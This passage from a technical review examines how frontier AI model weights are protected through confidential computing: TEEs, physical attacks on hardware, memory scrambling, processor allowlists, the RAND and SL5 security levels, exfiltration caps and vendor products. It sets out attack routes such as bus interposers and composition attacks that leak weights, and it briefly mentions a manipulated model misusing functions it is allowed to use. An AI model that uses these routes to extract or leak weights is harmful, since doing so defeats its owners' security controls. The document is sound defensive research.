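None of these attacks read an accelerator's HBM. NVIDIA promises protection against a host administrator who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, someone who copies weights from disk, and ordinary debugging tools. Even people with privileged access, including data-centre support staff, should be unable to see the weights "through normal platform control". NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels, so it does not promise protection against a technician who opens the server.

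The exclusions also cover most of position 4. NVIDIA excludes flawed inference code, compromised key-release administrators, malicious software images from the model provider, and applications that record users' data.

The H100 and probably its successors hold the weights in plaintext in HBM, although *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 encrypts HBM. This memory is hard to probe because it sits inside the chip package with the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of third-party notes, lists opening the package and probing the memory among the attacks excluded from the threat model, and describes this as physically destructive. But a thief may not need to open the accelerator. In NVIDIA's usual arrangement, the CPU's TEE receives the data key and decrypts the weights first, and the published attacks show that someone with physical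 access to the server can break that TEE.

### Scattering the weights in memory

CloakLM, a system that Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is meant to make a raw copy of an accelerator's memory hard to use. Serving programs normally store weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so someone who copies the memory can work out which numbers belong to which layer. Unencrypted traffic from the CPU to the accelerator reveals a similar order, and earlier researchers had rebuilt a complete neural network from it.

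CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages, which it can reshuffle while the model runs. It also fills the link with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it. The weights remain unencrypted, and the secret is the map of where each page belongs.

Jain and colleagues tested this on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When CloakLM wasn't protecting a model, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of it from a copy of memory in about eight hours, by trying arrangements until a known input gave the right output. With CloakLM, they judged that rebuilding even 64 megabytes in that time was infeasible. That much data fills 32 pages, which can be in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ different orders. Having so many possible orders protects the model only if an attacker has to get the whole order right at once, as in this test. An attacker who could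 check parts of the order separately would have far fewer possibilities to try.

The overhead is small. A shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and occasional shuffling had no measurable effect on the speed of the running model. The dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time of the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest. It also raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes over the link from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, but that delay would do little to stop a thief who has the server for a day.

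Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They accept that anyone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data at some level, and that attackers may find ways around the scheme. CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy host, because whoever controls the host can read the map. It therefore gives no protection in position 2 and makes sense only as an addition to a TEE. The researchers tested it on NVIDIA's L40S, which has GDDR6 memory rather than HBM, and used software to simulate the tap on the link.

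### The case for protected hardware

Defenders of TEEs can answer that the physical attacks require a thief to reach an authorised server, open it, fit a device to its memory, take control of its software and work undisturbed until they have the key. Guards, staff checks and control over repairs make this harder, and a hacker working remotely can't do it.

Breaking protected hardware now takes less skill and time, though. WireTap took under an hour once the interposer was in place, and Chuang and colleagues chose second-hand equipment to show that hobbyists could afford it. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, gives data-centre maintenance staff and governments conducting large-scale surveillance as examples of who might get the necessary access. The owner of a frontier model has most reason to worry about these same groups.

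An owner can at least make sure that a key from a stranger's server is useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors that are known to be in one. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with certificates:

1. While a server is in a secure site, the organisation that runs it reads the processor's unique identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
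2. The organisation signs a certificate for that identifier.
3. When the server later presents evidence, the verifier checks it in the usual way and then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organisation's certificate.

A thief can't impersonate a listed server using another server's key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. The check added about five milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that shows which provider runs a machine.

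Sakurai excludes attackers who have access to the organisation's own machines, and leaves the physical security of those machines to the organisation. The list therefore means that an attacker must break a processor in the owner's fleet, rather than any genuine processor in the world. A dishonest technician inside the data centre is still a threat.

Revocation can stop a compromised server from getting the key again, and Sakurai points out that an organisation can revoke its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. But the owner first has to know about the compromise. The theft of a whole server is obvious, whereas KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Tamper response, in which a server erases its secrets when someone opens the case, would leave the intruder much less to extract.

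These attacks don't help a thief who has only the weight file (position 1), provided that the broker accepts only listed machines, because the file is still encrypted under a random 256-bit key. If the broker accepts any genuine processor, this protection is much weaker, because the same thief could buy a server and forge the evidence.

The defence is also weaker when the developer gives the model to a customer to run, as with OPAQUE's manifest. The customer has the server from the start, can spend as long as they like attacking it and will not report themselves. A contract and a list of approved processors may still deter an established company, but they can't physically stop it from opening its own machines.

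### When the machine itself falls into the wrong hands

Someone who holds an authorised AI server is in a similar position to ESET's analysts once they could use the computers infected with InvisiMole, because the server must be able to obtain the key to run the model. The holder's task is harder than ESET's, however. A TEE gives the weights only to the approved program, so the holder has to break the hardware or find a flaw in that program.

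Attackers also have plenty of time, because weights stay decrypted for as long as the model is in service, whereas a malware payload has to be unencrypted only while it runs, which may be brief. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software-only attack that captured much shorter-lived secrets from ordinary workstation GPUs, with no TEE involved. The attack recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in the GPU's memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Copying the entire memory took more than ten seconds, which was far too slow to catch those keys, but a model's weights would still be there when the copy finished.

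## What security standards ask for and what is on offer

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. The most demanding standards for protecting model weights require defences against these attacks, and no accelerator on sale seems to meet those standards in full.

### RAND's two highest levels

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

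Level 4 calls for confidential computing, on three conditions:

1. The TEE protects against physical attack.
2. The TEE itself generates the key that encrypts the weights, and is the only place that stores it.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that the owner has specified and audited in advance. That code outputs the model's answers and nothing else.

GPUs available in 2024 did not meet the first condition. The second condition rules out an ordinary key broker, which stores the key outside the TEE and then sends it in.

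For level 5, RAND offers two ways to store weights, either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The new kind would hold the weights as well as the key, and its circuits would limit it to running and fine-tuning the model. RAND knew of no such device. RAND also asked for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, presumably by mistake, since the standard has only four levels.

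Level 5 also forbids any way of recovering a lost key, so an owner couldn't keep the separate backup that makes it easy to replace a broken accelerator. They would need a second module that already held the weights, and RAND leaves open whether and how modules should copy weights to one another.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. They disagreed much more about what would stop a determined state. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

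### Proposals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed extending trusted computing from CPUs to accelerators. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine and unaltered. The weights would stay encrypted until loaded onto a GPU, and a developer could encrypt them so that only particular GPUs or groups of GPUs could decrypt them.

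OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" and expected it to have flaws, because confidential computing on CPUs had already had several. OpenAI also suggested research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in.

Certificate authorities guard their most sensitive keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), and RAND sees this as a precedent for keeping model weights in one. OpenAI points out that an authority can keep its root key offline permanently, whereas a model is useful mainly when people can reach it online. Existing secure hardware can also perform only a limited set of operations, so the precedent supports RAND's idea only if somebody can build an HSM powerful enough to run a frontier model.

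Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends encryption in use against attackers who have already broken into the servers. In principle, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect a model from its first training run to its deployment. Running a finished model in a TEE is easier than training it there, because training requires larger changes to the infrastructure and makes debugging harder.

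Google DeepMind describes the aim as keeping weights encrypted "at all time", which is too strong because a TEE has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. It also says that TEEs encrypt data leaving the processor, including data in memory. This description fits the Intel and AMD CPUs it names better than the H100, whose high-bandwidth memory is unencrypted. Google DeepMind presents this as an approach and doesn't claim that its own models run this way.

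### The SL5 draft

The most detailed requirements come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit named after RAND's fifth security level. It wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In version 0.1 of its standard, from March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to prepare.

They assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

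The draft treats the host as hostile, so the accelerator has to protect itself:

1. The weights arrive at the accelerator encrypted.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the weights, using keys from a store that the host can't access.
4. It encrypts any data that it is about to return, and only then lets the host reach that memory again.

The table compares the main hardware requirements with NVIDIA's accelerators.

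| Requirement in the SL5 draft | What NVIDIA's hardware does |
|---|---|
| An identity key built in during manufacture, for example in fuses | The H100 has one |
| Key storage that the host can't access | On the H100, only a small security processor can use the identity key |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | On Blackwell, this depends on a TEE in the CPU |
| Decryption only inside the accelerator | In the usual arrangement, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights first |
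| Encrypted links between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but Hopper doesn't |
| Checks on all code that the accelerator runs | On Blackwell, these depend on a TEE in the CPU |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | NVIDIA excludes physical attacks |

Blackwell depends on the CPU for both memory isolation and code checks, which Thiergart and colleagues identify as a gap. The 2025 attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs make this gap more serious. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, avoids the problem because it doesn't require the owner to trust the CPU.

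The tamper protection has to cover the accelerator's processing cores and memory as well as its key store. The chip should detect interference, and it may respond by erasing its secrets. Jain and colleagues point out that bypassing the firmware or physical probing could expose the weights in HBM.

The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

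### Limiting what leaves and what runs

An attacker who influenced the approved software (position 4) could make it send the weights out through a legitimate connection, even if the accelerator met every requirement in the table. The SL5 draft therefore limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights and which programs can run on those machines.

It places those machines in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave each enclave. The cap works no matter what software the attacker controls, and even if nobody notices the theft. It relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need.

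Thiergart and colleagues don't set a numerical limit on outgoing data, but RAND's report gives two. At level 4, the total data leaving a protected installation over all connections might be limited to 5% of the size of the weights per year. At level 5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network, and several people must approve each transfer.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that models still perform decently with four bits per weight, and that a quarter of some models' weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies the two caps to a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

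| What the thief copies | Size | At 5% of the model's size a year | At 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2 TB | 20 years | 40 months |
| Four bits of every weight | 500 GB | 5 years | 10 months |
| Four bits of a quarter of the weights | 125 GB | 15 months | 11 weeks |

RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the weights are effectively no more than a tenth of the file's size. For a model of this size, the monthly cap looks too high unless the people approving transfers are also careful.

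These caps could seriously limit a public service. Five per cent of two terabytes a year is about 3.2 kilobytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens of English text. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single B200 running a small model in confidential mode produced 1,179 tokens a second. RAND allows several protected installations, each with its own copy of the weights, so a company could divide its machines into groups, each with a separate allowance. But an attacker who controlled several groups could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

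The SL5 draft largely avoids this conflict because it mainly covers models that a company uses internally, especially to automate AI research. The company can also process more of the output inside the enclave. It might remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the final answer, or send out a plan for an experiment and have a less capable model run it elsewhere.

Training across several sites would be much harder, because each enclave has to be in one building and any transfer above the cap has to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that sites could exchange training updates once a day on such media, but they accept that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule.

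A bandwidth cap doesn't protect the data key. At 3.2 kilobytes a second, sending out a 32-byte key would take a hundredth of a second, and a thief who already had the encrypted file could then decrypt it. RAND's second and third conditions are therefore important, because they keep the key inside the TEE and forbid the approved code from outputting it.

A cap also can't stop people from learning about a model from its ordinary answers. Google DeepMind cites research in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or architectural details through an inference service. Someone could also use the answers to train an imitation. Google DeepMind suggests detecting such attempts and limiting suspicious users if the threat proves realistic.

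### Why approved code needs checking in combination

Only software that the company has tested and signed may run inside a Weight Enclave, so engineers can't type in new code and run it there. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

Signing each program is not enough, because an attacker may be able to combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. RAND's report gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a chosen position. A single call reveals almost nothing, but someone who calls it for every position gets the whole model. A function that lets engineers choose how to calculate the model's error can also leak the weights.

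The draft suggests two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or developers could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, either separately or together. Neither is routine, and the draft leaves open whether they are feasible for training or for interpretability research, in which people study how a model works internally. RAND notes that much of the popular software for interpretability and debugging gives users full access to the weights.

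Position 4 also includes influence over the key broker. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. A company could enforce this by splitting a secret between them, much as Riordan and Schneier suggested splitting an environmental key. An attacker with one stolen administrator account then couldn't change the release policy, but two authorised people acting together still could.

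### What companies offer

NVIDIA has published a reference design for running a protected model on a customer's own servers, and its *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties. The model provider decides which software may run but has no access to the customer's systems. The server operator keeps the machines running but never gets the weights or keys. The key-release authority manages the policy and, by default, doesn't administer the host or the virtual machine. The parties don't have to show each other all their source code, though NVIDIA accepts that especially sensitive deployments may need a source review or a reproducible build.

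For customers who use Kubernetes, NVIDIA also promotes Confidential Containers, which run each group of programs inside its own small protected virtual machine. The model stays encrypted until attestation succeeds, mainly to prevent theft by whoever owns the infrastructure. This protection is weaker than RAND's level 4 because NVIDIA's design does not cover physical attacks and relies on trusting the people who administer key release.

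VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, from the generation after Blackwell, encrypts every bus (the connections that carry data between components). That would close some of the gaps the SL5 draft lists, but encrypted buses alone don't protect the chip from tampering or end its reliance on the CPU's TEE.

Microsoft's guidance *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends releasing weights and keys only to attested software, and treating the release as a lease that the software has to renew, as OPAQUE's manifest does. Because disconnected sites can't receive revocations as they happen, it advises them to check evidence locally and postpone risky operations if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence.

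The guidance also covers part of position 4. Microsoft recommends that the owner check the computer that built the software or model files, using the same kind of evidence used to check the machine that runs them. A signature shows who approved a file, but it may not show whether an intruder controlled the computer that produced it. Microsoft acknowledges that these checks don't stop a manipulated model from misusing functions it is allowed to use.

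Smaller companies have similar systems at different stages of development. Red Hat and Tinfoil are "investigating" a package that contains the encrypted model and can be opened only in an attested TEE, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*. Chutes, which sells computing for AI models, has published the code for its own system. In *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Chutes warns that some other products attest only the CPU and leave the GPU and its memory outside the protected area. A customer could receive valid evidence from such a product while the weights sat unprotected on the GPU.

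Most claims about how well these products protect weights come only from companies that sell them. These include NVIDIA's statements about its reference design and Confidential Containers, and Chutes' statements about its own product and its competitors'. Outsiders can check Chutes' design by reading its published code, but they need attestation to confirm that its servers run that code. Independent researchers have tested some of the underlying hardware, and the TEE.fail team passed NVIDIA's attestation while leaving the model unprotected.

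### Whether frontier laboratories use it

Experts still rate confidential computing highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible improvements to AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

Neither reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness. That score accounted for the effort required and how much work was already under way, so a low rank doesn't mean the participants thought the technology ineffective. The low rank may partly reflect work that chipmakers, cloud providers and AI companies are already doing.

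The ranking is also not fully independent of the earlier proposals. Two of the paper's authors helped write RAND's 2024 report. Three work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic and helped plan the workshop. However, the participants chose the ranking, not the authors, and the paper discloses Irregular's commercial interests.

No frontier laboratory appears to have said publicly that it encrypts its main models' weights so that only attested hardware can decrypt them. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and separately Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to production. They describe the gap between demonstrations and production systems as "substantial".

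OpenAI has come closest to making such a statement. In a document about its partnerships with foreign governments, it says that the protections for its model deployments include "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards". Those phrases could describe weights tied to particular GPUs, but they could equally describe ordinary security chips and disk encryption. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements", which is evidence that it is investing in hardware security but not that it has deployed it.

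In their paper, Anthropic and Pattern Labs set out principles for designing a system but don't claim that Claude runs on one. Irregular calls the work a step "toward a future" in which companies can deploy powerful models with such guarantees.

The lack of a public statement is only weak evidence that nobody does this. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences private, and RAND's level 4 includes treating important details of weight security as sensitive.

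Apple, Google and Meta already use similar technology in production to run AI models without letting the host see users' requests, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Such a system can also keep weights encrypted outside its protected area, but protecting users' requests does not require this. The post gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027.

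A launch would not necessarily protect every copy of a model. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre where a company deploys them. If a laboratory served customers from attested accelerators but kept an unencrypted copy on a research cluster, a thief would target the cluster.
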